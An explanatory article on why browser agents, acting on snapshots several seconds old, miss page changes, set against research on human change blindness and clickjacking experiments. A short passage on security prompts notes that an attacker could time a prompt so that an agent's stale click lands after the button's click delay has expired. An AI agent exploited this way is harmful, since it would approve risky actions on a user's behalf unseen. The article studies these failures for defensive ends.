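# How browser agents miss page changes that people watching the screen can see

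## How browser agents look at a page between actions

A browser agent is a program that uses a web browser on a person's behalf. Given an instruction such as "buy me a ticket for Friday's concert", it opens pages, clicks and types until it has finished the job. An AI model picks the actions, and ordinary software carries them out.

A browser agent works from separate snapshots of the page, not a continuous view. Each snapshot captures the page once, as an image or as structured text, and the agent bases its next action on it. Several seconds usually pass between the snapshot and the action, and the page can change a lot in that time.

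Suppose a person wants one ticket to a concert and has $90 to spend, and a second buyer with the same budget has left the job to an agent. Both have the same page open. It took a few seconds to load, and it now lists the available seats, each with a price and a Buy button. Seat F12 is at the top, at $80. The next eight seconds might go like this (the events are invented, the length of the delay is realistic):

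| Seconds | On the page | The agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | F12 heads the list at $80 | Software captures a snapshot |
| 2 | A notice appears: "Prices are about to rise" | Model is working on the snapshot |
| 3 | Someone offers seat A3 for $140. It goes in at the top, and F12 moves down one line | Still working |
| 4 | The price of F12 goes up to $95 | Still working |
| 5 | The notice disappears | Still working |
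| 6.5 | | The click reaches the page |
| 8 | | Software captures the next snapshot |

If either buyer gets as far as the payment page, the site will add a booking fee of $18.

The person buying has the page in view the whole time and so has the chance to notice each change, though people overlook some. The agent can't see what happens between its snapshots. It bases its click at 6.5 seconds on the page as it was at 0 seconds, and the snapshot at 8 seconds shows only the resulting page, with no trace of the notice.

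### The loop, step by step

*Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use* (Li and Shi, 2026) describes the cycle that current agents run. For the ticket, one cycle goes as follows.

1. The software captures the page and sends the snapshot to the model, together with the instruction and a history of earlier steps.
2. The model works out what to do and replies with an action from a small set (click, type, scroll, wait, finish). Here it is a click on the Buy button for F12.
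3. The software performs the click in the browser.
4. The software waits a short time for the page to respond.
5. The software captures the page again, and the cycle repeats until the model declares the task finished.

Programmers often set the wait in step 4 to a fixed length. Sample code in Anthropic's developer guide *Computer use tool*, as of 1 December 2026, pauses for half a second after a click. Sample code that Google offered in September 2026 waits up to five seconds for the page to load, then one more second. A fixed wait can cause other errors when it is too short for a slow page.

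Models often receive several images at once. Li and Shi point out that the extra images are snapshots from earlier steps, so they don't show what happened between captures.

### What a snapshot holds, and where a click goes

An image snapshot is a screenshot, and a text snapshot comes from the page's internal structure. The browser keeps every page as a tree of elements, the DOM (Document Object Model). It also maintains a simpler accessibility tree for screen readers, which lists each button, field and heading with its label. The accessibility tree is much more compact. In *Building Browser Agents*, Vardanyan (2025) shows a form field that takes more than 100 lines of page code but only a few lines of accessibility text.

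Many agents use both accessibility text and screenshots. The agent run by Vardanyan's company, FillApp, gets fresh accessibility text after every interaction and takes a screenshot only when the text is not enough. As of 28 October 2026, Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, a separate guide for agents that stay inside web pages, similarly recommended reading the accessibility tree first and taking screenshots when layout or images matter.

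Whether an agent uses an image or text makes only a small difference to timing, because either one describes the page at a single moment. A text snapshot of the ticket page taken at 0 seconds would be just as out of date at 6.5 seconds as a screenshot.

A text snapshot of a page can take time to produce. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025), a study of where agents spend their time, found that building an accessibility tree took between 3 and 26 seconds, depending on how many elements the application had open. The study tested desktop programs, with office software among the slowest, so these times are weak evidence about ordinary web pages. But a page with that many elements can change while the software is still building the snapshot.

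A text snapshot can also omit parts of the page by design. In Anthropic's browser tool, the model can request only the interactive elements, which keeps the text short. On the ticket page, that would return the Buy buttons but might well omit the prices beside them, if the prices are plain text. An agent whose snapshot never included the old price can't compare it with the new one.

The same tool has an exception to the rule that agents get only separate moments. Developers can switch on two functions that return the browser's console messages and network requests from the whole interval since the last read. These logs are meant for programmers, however, and a notice that appears briefly on the screen may not leave anything readable in them.

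Clicks also come in two forms, and the choice between them matters more. A coordinate click goes to a position on the screen and hits whatever is there when it lands. An element click goes to a specific page element, even if that element has moved. The model saw F12's Buy button at the top of the list, so a coordinate click there at 6.5 seconds hits the button for A3, at $140. An element click hits F12's button, now one line lower, and gets the right seat, but at $95, which is over budget, because the click specifies only the button and not the price that the model saw.

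Anthropic recommends clicking by element reference when a page has a usable accessibility tree, because these clicks still work when the layout shifts. A reference stays valid until the tab goes to another page or the DOM changes materially. Coordinates are the fallback for content that the tree does not describe, such as anything drawn on a canvas, which could easily include an interactive seat map. As of September 2026, the click command in Google's browser tool took only coordinates.

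### How long the gap lasts

The observation-to-action gap is the time from the snapshot to the moment the resulting action reaches the page. Xu measured it in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (April 2026), using an Ubuntu desktop in a virtual machine with Claude Opus 4.6 choosing the actions. Xu logged when the software captured the screenshot (T_obs) and when it sent the mouse or keyboard event (T_act), then calculated the gap as Δ = T_act − T_obs. Over ten tasks from OSWorld, a standard test set of 369 real computer tasks, the gap averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds.

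That average comes from a small sample of ten tasks, which mixed file handling and terminal commands with browsing. The spread is wide (a standard deviation of 3.59 seconds), and if the ten count as independent measurements, the standard error of the average is a little over a second. Xu also reports 45 trials on a plain checkout form with one prominent order button, where the gap averaged 4.06 seconds and varied by only about half a second. This second figure is probably a better guide to a browser agent on an easy page.

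For agents that operate Android phones, Xu quotes a range of 4.18 to 15.43 seconds from earlier work.

Li and Shi, writing in June 2026, give a figure of 3 to 5 seconds for the interval from one snapshot to the next, which covers the model's work, the action and the pause afterwards. This interval includes Xu's gap, so it would be longer than that gap on the same machine and task. Their figure is shorter because the models, tasks and machines differ, and because they offer it as a typical value. The two sets of numbers are compatible, but subtracting one from the other would not give a meaningful result. For agents of early to mid 2026, a gap of three or four seconds on a simple page and sometimes more than ten on a hard one seems about right.

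Browser agents spend most of their running time on model calls. In 2025, Abhyankar and colleagues timed Agent S2, then a leading open-source agent, on 37 OSWorld tasks, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the main model. Two kinds of model call, planning the next action and reflecting on whether the last one had worked, took 75% to 94% of the time, depending on the application. In the four tasks that used Chrome, planning took 51.9% of the time, reflection 36.0%, taking screenshots 1.6%, and carrying out the actions 1.7%.

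Agent S2 takes its screenshot right after an action, then reflects, plans, and works out where to click, so almost all of each step passes between looking at the page and acting on it. A faster model, or one that thinks less before each click, would shorten this gap, but a faster browser would hardly change it. Google lets developers set how much its model thinks, and describes the setting as a balance between action quality and speed.

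Abhyankar and colleagues also found that steps late in a task could take three times as long as steps at the start, because the agent sent the model its full, growing history each time. In a purchase, the late steps involve money, so the agent would be slowest at about the point where the $18 fee appears.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to newer agents. Agent S2 was very slow by today's standards, taking over 40 minutes on one 50-step task, or about 48 seconds a step. Some later designs keep the history short. In November 2025, Vardanyan reported that a compressed history stayed at around 12,600 tokens (the units of text a model processes), while the full history passed 43,000 after 15 actions.

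In Z Potentials' *深度｜a16z对谈OpenAI产品负责人* (2026), a Chinese-language account of a podcast published on 8 November, Ari Weinstein and James Sun of OpenAI's computer-use team say their agents now work faster than an ordinary person and are approaching the speed of expert users. The measurements above all come from older models, so today's gaps may well be shorter. But the claim is about how fast an agent works, and an agent can work faster while looking at the page less often.

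None of the measured gaps includes time spent waiting for a human. OpenAI (October 2026) and Google (September 2026) both advise developers to have the user confirm a purchase before the agent makes it. If the agent takes its snapshot, asks "Buy F12 for $80?" and then clicks based on that snapshot after the user answers, the gap lasts as long as the user takes to reply, which could be minutes. Google's sample instructions to the model include a reminder to fetch the latest screen after the user confirms.

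### Several actions after one look

In the simplest loop, the agent looks at the page, takes one action and looks again. The main vendors have moved away from this. OpenAI's preview tool returned one action per call, but by June 2026 its replacement returned a list of actions. OpenAI's developer guide from that month, *Computer use*, told developers to run every action on the list before taking the next screenshot.

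By October OpenAI was recommending that its GPT-6 Astra model go further and write short programs to operate the browser. A single program can combine many actions with loops and conditions. OpenAI advises returning a new screenshot after a short group of actions.

Anthropic's tool, as of December 2026, also accepts several actions in one reply, such as a click, typing and a screenshot. The model usually ends a group with a screenshot, but developers may have to ask for one if they want it every time. They can also limit the model to one action per reply, which adds round trips. In Google's sample code from September, the software runs all the actions the model requested, then takes one screenshot and attaches it to the result of every action. After three clicks, the model therefore receives three copies of the final screen and doesn't see the two earlier states.

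Grouping lengthens the gap for every action after the first. Say the first action reaches the page Δ seconds after the snapshot, and each action with its pause takes w seconds. Then action number i reaches the page after

Δ + (i − 1) × w

seconds. In Google's sample code w is at least one second, because of the fixed sleep. With a gap of 4 seconds, the fifth action in a group lands at least 8 seconds after the agent last looked.

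The best numbers on the trade-off come from Vardanyan, who had an agent running on GPT-5.1 fill in a form with 28 fields. Taking one action at a time, the agent needed 38 calls and 245.1 seconds. With grouped actions, it needed 10 calls and 104.5 seconds, less than half the time. But the average time per call, calculated from these totals, rose from about 6.5 seconds to about 10.5, so the agent went longer between looks at the page. The test covered only one form and one model, and the averages combine thinking and typing time, but one would expect grouping actions to lengthen the gaps between looks.

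On a form like that, the longer blind period probably does no harm, because the fields do not move and typing a name does not affect the postcode. On the ticket page, it can. Suppose the agent clicks Buy for F12, chooses electronic delivery and presses Continue as one group of actions. The model planned the last two before seeing the result of the first. If the first click selected A3 instead, the other two will advance the purchase of the wrong ticket.

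Anthropic tells developers to run a group's actions in order, stop at the first failure and report the rest as not executed. But only an action that could not run counts as a failure, so a click that lands on the wrong seat does not stop the group. Anthropic also warns that its model sometimes assumes an action succeeded without checking. Because a group can complete a multistep action within one turn, Anthropic wants any human confirmation to come before each individual action.

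Programs written by the model are a partial exception, because they can read the DOM as they run. A program could look up the price of F12 immediately before clicking and stop if it is above $90, but only if the model included that check. Any change the program doesn't check for goes unseen until the next snapshot.

### Still images, so far

As of late 2026, the developer tools of all three companies still work from static images and text, as their formats make fairly clear. Anthropic's computer tool accepts only text and images as results (December), and its browser tool accepts those plus a list of open tabs (October). In OpenAI's guide, the software sends back screenshots and text output (October), and in Google's it sends a screenshot of the page and its URL (September). Gemini 4, Google's newest family of models, seems to have brought no change. Undated documentation from Orgo, which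 supplies computers for agents to operate, describes the same tool, which takes a screenshot and returns a batch of actions.

Li and Shi wrote in June 2026 that every agent they knew of used one still image per step rather than video. They had looked at agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as well as several open ones. They were proposing their own system that watches the screen between steps, so they had some reason to stress the gap, but they also had good reason to search for rivals.

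Consumer products may work differently from what developer documentation describes. OpenAI does not disclose how Atlas, the browser it launched in October 2025, perceives a page. When Vardanyan tested it that month, more than a year ago, it behaved like an agent working from screenshots and struggled for minutes at a time to pick the right day in a small calendar.

Google and OpenAI both offer live interfaces to models that take in continuous input, which a better browser agent could use. Li and Shi found that models for live speech recognized spoken instructions accurately but could not act on them in a browser without extra software. They also cite earlier work in which models did worse at computer tasks with video than without it, and they argue that retraining an agent's model on video is expensive and that nobody has shown it working at scale. An agent that watches continuously may have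 shipped since June.

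## What people notice and miss while watching a page

A person watching the ticket page can see every change on it. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) goes further and assumes that people notice such changes. Its example is the Forbes home page, where an advertisement loads shortly after the rest and covers part of what was there. An agent that has already chosen where to click can hit the advertisement, but the paper says such changes are "easy to notice and avoid" for human users. This is a passing remark in a paper about agents, with no study cited to support it, yet much of the supposed advantage of watching over taking snapshots depends on it.

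The claim needs three premises:

1. People take in the screen continuously.
2. Someone who views a screen continuously will see the changes on it.
3. People see a change soon enough to stop a click that the change has made wrong.

Psychologists have tested the first two for decades, mostly with letters and photographs. Security researchers have tested the last on pages and apps built to deceive people. All three hold up fairly well when a large, sudden change appears right where a person is looking, which is roughly the Forbes case. They hold up much less well when the change is small, the page is busy or the person is thinking about something else.

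### How much of the screen a person takes in

Light from the whole screen reaches the eye except during blinks, but what people see is patchier. The eye jumps from point to point, and the image blurs during each jump. In 1992 a student named John Grimes showed a conference audience that people fail to notice large changes to a photograph if the change happens during one of these jumps. Rensink (2018) recalls in *To Have Seen or Not to Have Seen* that the audience was stunned, because most people then believed that we see everything in front of our eyes.

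According to Rensink, people also have to be attending to an item at the moment it changes to consciously see the change. Later experiments with simplified displays suggested that people can follow about four items, or four groups of items, at a time. The ticket page lists at least nine seats, each with a price and a button, so a buyer who treats each line as one group could still follow only about half the list.

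Rensink also warns that this limit applies to seeing things change and is little evidence of how much of a motionless scene people take in. A buyer could understand the page's layout well and still miss a price increase.

People sample the screen too, but much faster than an agent does. An event on the screen can also draw their attention, which can't happen to an agent between snapshots.

### What draws the eye

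The best-studied event of this kind is the sudden appearance of something new. Yantis and Jonides proposed in 1984 that such onsets capture attention automatically, and tested the idea in four experiments in *Abrupt visual onsets and selective attention* (1990). People had to identify a target letter among other letters, one of which appeared abruptly. A cue in the middle of the display showed them where to attend, and the experimenters varied how long the cue lasted and how reliable it was. In some cases, people could ignore the sudden letter when the cue had already directed their attention elsewhere.

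Christ and Abrams (2006), in *Abrupt onsets cannot be ignored*, got a different result when they kept people from moving their eyes to the target in advance. New letters distracted these people even though they were using the cue. If eye position explains the disagreement, a buyer already staring at one button is less likely to look up when a notice appears in the corner.

In three experiments with letters, Abrams and Christ found in *Motion onset captures attention* (2003) that people identified a moving letter no faster than still ones. They were faster when the letter had only just started to move, even though the movement gave no hint about which letter was the target. On a web page, this would mean that a line that suddenly starts to slide draws attention, while a banner that has been rotating since the page loaded draws no more than still content.

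Other researchers objected that the animation in those experiments ran at only 15 frames a second, and that its jerkiness had drawn people's attention. In *Motion onset really does capture attention*, Smith and Abrams (2018) responded by using real movement, with two small motors beside a monitor that each turned a yellow bar next to a letter. People identified the target letter fastest when the bar beside it had just begun to turn.

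In their other experiment, on an ordinary screen, when a new letter appeared at the same moment as another letter began to move, the new letter got the attention. Each experiment had only twelve participants. In the on-screen one, Smith and Abrams report no significant advantage for letters that started moving over letters that stayed still, even when nothing new appeared, so the evidence that sudden appearance draws attention is firmer than the evidence that movement does.

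In the ticket example, seat A3 enters the list at 3 seconds, and F12 moves down a line at the same time. The buyer would probably look at A3, which they don't want, but seeing it is still useful because it tells them the list has changed. However, these experiments measured how quickly people could name a letter, and someone who looks at a change quickly may still not work out what it means for their purchase.

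### Large changes that people miss

*To See or Not to See* (Rensink, O'Regan and Clark, 1997) is the classic evidence against the claim that people notice changes on a screen they are watching. The study used 48 color photographs of real scenes, each paired with an altered version in which an object had moved, changed color or disappeared. The two versions alternated on the screen, switching every 640 milliseconds, with a gray blank of 80 milliseconds between images. Ten people watched each sequence and pressed a key when they saw what was changing. They then had to describe the change, so guessing didn't help.

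Change blindness is the failure to see a change in plain view. In one experiment, people took 10.9 seconds on average to find a change in a part of the scene that was of marginal interest, and more than 50 seconds for some pictures. They took 4.7 seconds to find changes to objects of central interest. The experimenters had asked five other people to describe each scene, and counted an object as central if at least three mentioned it and as marginal if nobody did. The marginal changes were larger in area on average, so size does not explain the difference.

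When the experimenters removed the blanks, people found the changes in 0.9 seconds on average, and it no longer mattered whether the object was central or marginal. This is probably the best single piece of evidence for the claim about web users. An ordinary change makes a small flash of movement that draws attention to the spot. The blanks made the whole picture flash, which hid the local one.

Loading a new web page can hide the signal in a similar way. Syntagm, a usability consultancy, pointed out that a person who clicks a link often sees the old page, then a blank, then the new page, much as in the experiment. A change between the two pages, such as a total that now includes a fee, has no separate flash to draw the person's attention.

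People can also miss changes when the screen doesn't go blank. In *Change-blindness as a result of 'mudsplashes'*, O'Regan, Rensink and Clark (1999) briefly scattered a few small, high-contrast shapes over a picture, like mud on a windscreen, at the moment when something else in it changed. People missed large changes even though the shapes didn't cover them. An earlier abstract by the same researchers, *"Mud Splashes" Render Picture Changes Invisible* (1996), gives more detail of the method. Six shapes, each about a tenth of the picture's width, appeared for 80 milliseconds, and the picture changed every 6.2 seconds. People saw the change at once without the splashes, but with them they needed several changes, and sometimes many more, so the search must often have lasted well over ten seconds.

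Mud splashes are a fair model of a busy web page. Suppose the price of F12 goes up just as an advertisement loads, a counter changes and a chat window slides in. Each change causes a flash of movement, and the price change causes the smallest.

In these experiments the change kept repeating, so a person who took 10.9 seconds to notice it had about 17 chances to see it. A price on the ticket page usually changes only once. Anyone who misses the change has to remember the old price and compare it with the new one, but Rensink and colleagues proposed that new images overwrite the visual memory of anything a person was not attending to.

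The buyer, though, knows what matters. When the experimenters named the changing object in advance, people found it much faster, and when the cues were always correct, they found marginal objects almost as fast as central ones. Someone with $90 to spend has in effect received such a cue and will watch the price of F12. The same buyer might easily miss a change from "seated" to "standing".

People in the change blindness experiments knew that something would change. Inattentional blindness, the subject of a commentary by Rensink (2000), is the failure to see something unexpected while attending to something else. In the best-known demonstration, a film that Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris used in 1999, many people counting basketball passes do not see a person in a gorilla suit walk through the game. A buyer comparing seats when a notice appears is in much the same position, although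 watching a screen full of text is very different from watching a ball game.

People also learn what to ignore. *Clickjacking Revisited* (Akhawe, He and colleagues, 2014) describes an effect called filtering, in which people soon stop attending to a part of the screen where something keeps moving but never matters, and can then miss something new there. Web designers use the term banner blindness for a similar habit of skipping whatever looks like an advertisement. "Prices are about to rise" looks a lot like an advertisement, so a person might see it appear, take it for sales talk and forget it, and then know no more than the agent that never saw it.

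### Whether people can stop the click in time

People take a few hundred milliseconds to react to something they see. If seat A3 enters the list 200 milliseconds before the buyer clicks, the buyer selects the wrong seat, just as an agent would.

Some attacks on people exploit this delay. In clickjacking, a malicious page tricks a person into clicking something they did not mean to, sometimes by swapping in a different target just before the click. *Clickjacking* (Huang, Moshchuk and colleagues, 2012) tested several such attacks on 2,064 people recruited online, using harmless stand-ins for the real buttons. In one test, a button that would have given the attacker access to a person's Google account appeared under the pointer in the middle of a double-click. The researchers also tested three ways of protecting the button.

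| Protection | People tested | Clicked the button |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90 | 43 |
| Clicks don't count for the first 250 milliseconds | 91 | 2 |
| Clicks don't count for the first 500 milliseconds | 89 | 1 |
| Clicks don't count until the pointer has entered from outside | 88 | 0 |

Almost half of the unprotected group clicked, and the true weakness is probably greater. Of the 46 people who escaped by letting the test run out, 31 had computers that took more than half a second to show the button, by which time most double-clicks are over. Leaving those 31 out, 43 of the remaining 59 people clicked, or nearly three in four. (This is a rough figure, since the button may also have been slow for a few of the 43.)

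In the test behind the second line of the table, the delay discarded a click that was already on its way, and most people then had no reason to click again in the two seconds the test lasted. They may have noticed the new button, or they may just have finished their double-click, so the result doesn't show that people need only a quarter of a second to spot a swap.

Another of these tests suggests that people can notice a change in time to avoid it and still click. People played a clicking game for a chance at $100, and at some point a Facebook Like button replaced one of the targets. When the swap was carefully timed, 80 of 84 players clicked the button. When the button simply appeared as the next target, with no swap, 83 of 84 clicked it. According to the logs, many people moved the pointer around the button for several seconds before clicking. They had apparently seen it and clicked anyway,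 perhaps to finish the game.

Akhawe and colleagues divide a person's response into attention, understanding and action, a model they call crude. They built five games that each interfered with one or more of these steps. In every game, a Like button was fully visible for at least a second before the click, several times longer than a normal reaction time. Among the 568 people who played, the share who clicked it unknowingly ranged from 20% to 99%, depending on the game.

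The figure was 55% in a game that kept the player's eyes on a different part of the screen. The 20% came from a game in which players had practiced a fast sequence of clicks. Once the brain has sent off a practiced sequence, a "stop" signal often arrives too late.

These percentages leave out players who said afterwards that they had clicked on purpose. The exact rates are uncertain because Akhawe and colleagues took their questions from the earlier study by Huang and colleagues, who had seen signs that some participants lied in their answers. The basic finding is harder to dismiss, because even at the lowest rate, one player in five clicked a button that had been in plain view.

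Animation can also hide a change. In *TapTrap*, Beer, Squarcina and colleagues (2025) studied an attack on Android phones in which one app uses the animation between screens to conceal what the person is tapping. All 20 people in their test missed at least one version of the attack. TU Wien Informatics, the computer science faculty where most of the team works, explains that people feel they are still playing a game while they are operating a different app that they can't see. The team found no sign of the attack being used in 99,705 apps from Google's store, but judged about three quarters of those apps vulnerable to it.

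All of these pages and apps were designed to trick people, either by making a change at the worst moment or by hiding it altogether. The results show when people watching a page can be fooled, but they don't measure how often people click the wrong thing on an ordinary shop's website, which surely happens much less.

### Why security prompts keep people waiting

When a browser asks for permission to do something risky, such as installing an extension, the question can appear just as a person is clicking or typing something else, and that click could count as "yes". Browser makers therefore disable the button for a short time after it appears, so that a stray click does nothing and the person has time to see what is on the screen.

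As of 2014, Firefox disabled the buttons on such prompts until the prompt had been visible for a fixed time. Akhawe and colleagues reported that no other browser did this uniformly, and they suspected that the burden on users was the reason. Chrome instead required two clicks for some warnings. Huang and colleagues noted that unresponsive buttons had annoyed many users, so browser makers have to weigh protection against annoyance.

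A delay of this length is set for human reactions, and it does very little for an agent. Suppose that a prompt appears at a random moment during an agent's observation-to-action gap, which lasts Δ seconds, and that its buttons ignore clicks for the first T seconds. The delay catches the agent's outdated click only if the prompt appeared in the last T seconds of the gap, which happens with probability

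T / Δ

This holds as long as T is shorter than Δ. A half-second delay would catch about 12% of such clicks at Xu's average gap of about 4 seconds, and about 8% at the average gap of about 6.5 seconds. The other clicks would land after the buttons had become active. An attacker who knows roughly how long the agent takes could make the prompt appear early and bring the percentage close to zero.

### A person's gap compared with an agent's

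The same reasoning gives a rough measure of the human advantage. If a typical reaction time is 0.3 seconds, an attentive person may miss changes in the last 0.3 seconds before a click, while an agent may miss them at any point between its snapshot and its click. Xu's two averages for that gap are about 13 and 22 times as long as the reaction time. They are still about 4 to 7 times as long as the 0.9 seconds that people needed to identify a change in a photograph without blanks. To match an attentive person, an agent would have to click well under a second after taking its snapshot.

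The comparison between agents and people holds only while the person is paying attention. An agent's delay in noticing a change varies within limits, but a person's can range from a third of a second for a pop-up under the pointer to more than ten seconds for a detail that changes while something else flashes. A person who never looks won't notice the change at all. For small changes on a busy page, some people will do no better than an agent that takes a new snapshot every few seconds.

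People have another advantage, which the experiments on noticing changes mostly leave out. They normally look at a button while moving the pointer to it, so they can read the new price before clicking even if they didn't notice it change. If a seat goes from $80 to $95 while the buyer is looking out of the window, the buyer can still see "$95" next to the button and stop. The agent gets the same protection only if it looks at the page again just before it acts.

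We can only guess how much better people are than agents at noticing changes on real websites, because none of the experiments described here showed both the same changing page. The psychologists used letters and photographs, the security researchers used traps, and Xu timed an agent on a desktop computer. A fair test would give people and agents the same shopping task, change the same prices and buttons at the same moments, and count the wrong purchases. I expect people would do far better than agents when a button moves, but only somewhat better when a line of small print changes.

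## Four ways a correct decision can fail because of timing

An agent that buys the wrong seat may have misread the page. Or it may have read the page correctly and chosen the right button, and the page then changed before the click landed. The length of the observation-to-action gap indicates how much time the page had to change, but not what went wrong. *One Step, Four Clocks* (Chen and Wang, 2026) splits the gap into parts and shows that two clicks with the same gap can fail for different reasons.

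### Four events in one action

Chen and Wang record when each of four events happens:

- E: something changes in a way that matters to the task.
- O: an observation, such as a snapshot, becomes available to the agent's software.
- D: the decision is fixed, so the software can no longer alter the action.
- A: the application receives the action.

The observation-to-action gap runs from O to A. The model works between O and D, and only the delivery of the click happens between D and A.

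If a click was right for the snapshot but still failed, the page must have changed between O, when the snapshot was taken, and A, when the click happened. If the change came after D, when the software settled on the click, the click was still right at D, and Chen and Wang call the failure invalidated. If the change came before D and a newer snapshot showed it, but the agent used the old one, the failure is stale. If no snapshot showed the change in time, the agent missed it. In a late failure, the action arrives after the chance to act has passed.

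On the ticket page, with a coordinate click and invented times, the four look like this:

| Failure | Timeline in seconds | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missed | 0 (O): F12 looks fine. 2 (E): a notice appears, "F12 has a blocked view", and disappears at 5. 6.4 (D). 6.5 (A) | The agent buys a seat with a blocked view |
| Stale | 0 (O): F12 heads the list. 3 (E): A3 goes in above it. 4 (O): a second snapshot shows the new order. 6.4 (D): the agent still uses the first snapshot. 6.5 (A) | The click hits A3 |
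| Invalidated | 0 (O): F12 heads the list. 6.4 (D). 6.45 (E): A3 goes in above it. 6.5 (A) | The click hits A3 |
| Late | 0 (O): a countdown gives six seconds to buy F12. 6 (E): the offer closes. 6.4 (D). 6.5 (A) | The click does nothing |

The stale failure occurs mainly in software that keeps taking snapshots while its model works but can't use them in the decision already under way. An ordinary agent takes no snapshots during that time, so it rarely has a newer one available. If A3 enters the list at 3 seconds, such an agent misses the change.

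The types can overlap. Chen and Wang describe two runs of a task in which the agent has to click a notification before it disappears. The gap was 400 milliseconds in both runs, and both clicks failed. In the first run, the notification disappeared between D and A, so the click was invalidated. Faster delivery might have made it succeed. In the second run, the notification disappeared before D but was still in the latest snapshot, so the agent missed the change. Chen and Wang recommend fresher snapshots for the second case, but a fresher snapshot would only have prevented a pointless click. Both clicks also count as "late" because they arrived after the notification had gone.

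*Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) uses "stale" more broadly, for any action that was valid for the screenshot but has since become wrong because the screen changed. From here on, "stale action" has this wider meaning. It covers the last three rows of the table but not the first, where the page looks the same at 6.5 seconds as it did at 0.

### Running the same task paused, replayed and live

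To find out when timing causes a failure, Chen and Wang built ChronotopeGym, a set of five small tasks that can run under three conditions. In Paused, the task does not change until the agent has acted. In Live, the task keeps changing while the agent works, and the action counts only if it is right when the application receives it. In Replay, the agent gets the same changing pictures at the same times as in Live, but the application still accepts an answer that was right for the first picture.

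If an agent does worse in Replay than in Paused, the changing pictures must be confusing it. If it does worse in Live than in Replay, it fails because the task moved on, since the pictures are the same in both. One agent, which used separate models to plan an action and to locate its target, succeeded in 96% of Replay trials and 29% of Live ones.

| Task | What the agent has to do | What changes while it works |
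| --- | --- | --- |
| Disappearing Notification | Click a temporary button | The button disappears after 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 seconds |
| Moving Balloon | Click a balloon | It drifts sideways at a steady speed, or jumps once |
| Expiring Authenticator Code | Type the four-digit code on the screen | A new code replaces it after 2 seconds |
| Displaced Button | Click "Continue" on a form | A banner appears above the button after 2 seconds and pushes it down |
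| Reversing Trading Signal | Buy, sell or wait, following a fixed rule | The signal reverses after 2 seconds |

The Displaced Button task is a simpler version of the ticket page example, and its banner corresponds to seat A3. Chen and Wang also ran versions of some tasks in which the change came at 14 seconds, long after the agent had normally acted. If an agent failed one of these, it had got the task wrong for reasons other than timing.

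Most of the results come from 100 trials of each set-up with Qwen3.8-27B, a mid-sized open-weight model. When the notification stayed up for 4 seconds, the agent succeeded in every Paused and Replay trial but in no Live trial. It picked the right button each time, but took 5.3 seconds to respond. That is not unusually slow, as Xu measured an average gap of 6.51 seconds on desktop tasks.

The agent met the response deadline in both the balloon and trading signal tasks. Its success fell from 100% in Paused and Replay to 0% in Live anyway, so slowness in this sense does not explain the drop.

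In the balloon task, Chen and Wang then varied only which snapshot supplied the click position, keeping the model call and the times of D and A the same. At all three balloon speeds (4, 8 and 16 pixels per second), clicks aimed from the first snapshot always missed, while clicks aimed from the last snapshot before D always hit. This is the most useful experiment in the paper because it separates the age of the snapshot from the speed of the agent, which normally vary together.

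### Keeping, restarting or updating the click

Chronotope is Chen and Wang's own controller, the software between the model and the application. It keeps taking snapshots while the model works, and checks the proposed action against the newest one just before D. If everything still fits, it leaves the action unchanged. If only a detail such as a position or code is out of date, it updates that detail without calling the model. If the action itself no longer makes sense, it calls the model again.

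It can also leave the position blank until the last moment and fill it in from the newest snapshot. An element click on a web page works similarly.

The balloon task shows how the three responses compare. The table gives successful trials out of 100. The distance column is a calculation, speed multiplied by a delay of 5.3 seconds:

| Movement of the balloon | Distance moved before the first click lands | Keep | Restart | Update |
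| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 pixel/s | 5.3 pixels | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 pixels/s | 10.6 pixels | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 4 pixels/s | 21.2 pixels | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 8 pixels/s | 42.4 pixels | 0 | not reported | 100 |
| 16 pixels/s | 84.8 pixels | 0 | not reported | 100 |
| One jump of 96 pixels at 2 seconds | 96 pixels | 0 | 99 | 100 |

These distances are estimates because the 5.3 seconds come from the notification task. They are probably close, since an illustration in the paper shows a click landing 84 pixels from the balloon, about how far the balloon would drift in 5.3 seconds at 16 pixels per second.

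A click on the old position hits if the balloon has moved less than the distance from its center to its edge:

speed × delay < distance from center to edge

A click at the target's old position still hit after the target had moved about 11 pixels, but missed after it had moved about 21. If the agent aims at the target's center, the edge must be between those two distances from the center.

Restarting the model turned 100 hits into 100 misses when the balloon moved at 2 pixels per second. Chen and Wang had the model start again once the balloon had moved 6 pixels, which takes 3 seconds at that speed. The restart more than doubled the total response time, adding up to 6.1 seconds. In 6.1 seconds the balloon drifts 12.2 pixels, further than the 10.6 pixels it drifted before the original click. So even if the second call began from a new snapshot, its click would land further from the center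 than the first one.

The error could well have been larger. If the second call used a snapshot from the 3-second mark but didn't start until the first call finished, the picture would have been 8.4 seconds old when the click landed, and the balloon would have moved about 17 pixels. Either way, the click that was meant to use a fresher picture used an older one.

At 4 pixels per second, the balloon moves 21 pixels before the original click lands. If the second call takes the full 6.1 seconds, the balloon moves at least 24 pixels before the new click lands, so both clicks miss. At 1 pixel per second, the balloon takes 6 seconds to move 6 pixels. The original click lands before then, so the 100 in the restart column probably comes from that click alone.

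Updating takes a median of 1.2 milliseconds. Even at 16 pixels per second, the balloon moves only 0.02 pixels in that time, so the size of the target hardly matters.

Restarting did well when the change happened once and then stopped. It succeeded in 99 of 100 trials after the balloon's single jump, and in 98 of 100 when a new authenticator code replaced the old one. Keeping the original action failed every time in both tests. Most shifts on an ordinary web page are more like the jump than the drift. For example, an advertisement loads and the text moves down and stays there. Restarting should therefore work better on real pages than it did with the drifting balloon, though it can take another six seconds each time.

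A drawback of updating is that someone has to write the update for each task. The software has to identify the right balloon, or the four digits of the code. Updating still produced 99 hits out of 100 at 8 pixels per second when other balloons crossed the path of the right one. With UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a smaller model, updating raised the success rate at the same speed from 0% to only 69%.

Chen and Wang also compared Chronotope with Agent S3, a successor to the slow Agent S2, using the same 27-billion-parameter model in both. With 16 seconds to respond, Chronotope succeeded in 100% of trials and Agent S3 in 88%. With 8 seconds, Chronotope still succeeded in every trial, but Agent S3 succeeded in none. With 1 second, neither succeeded. Chronotope's response time was 85.5% shorter than Agent S3's.

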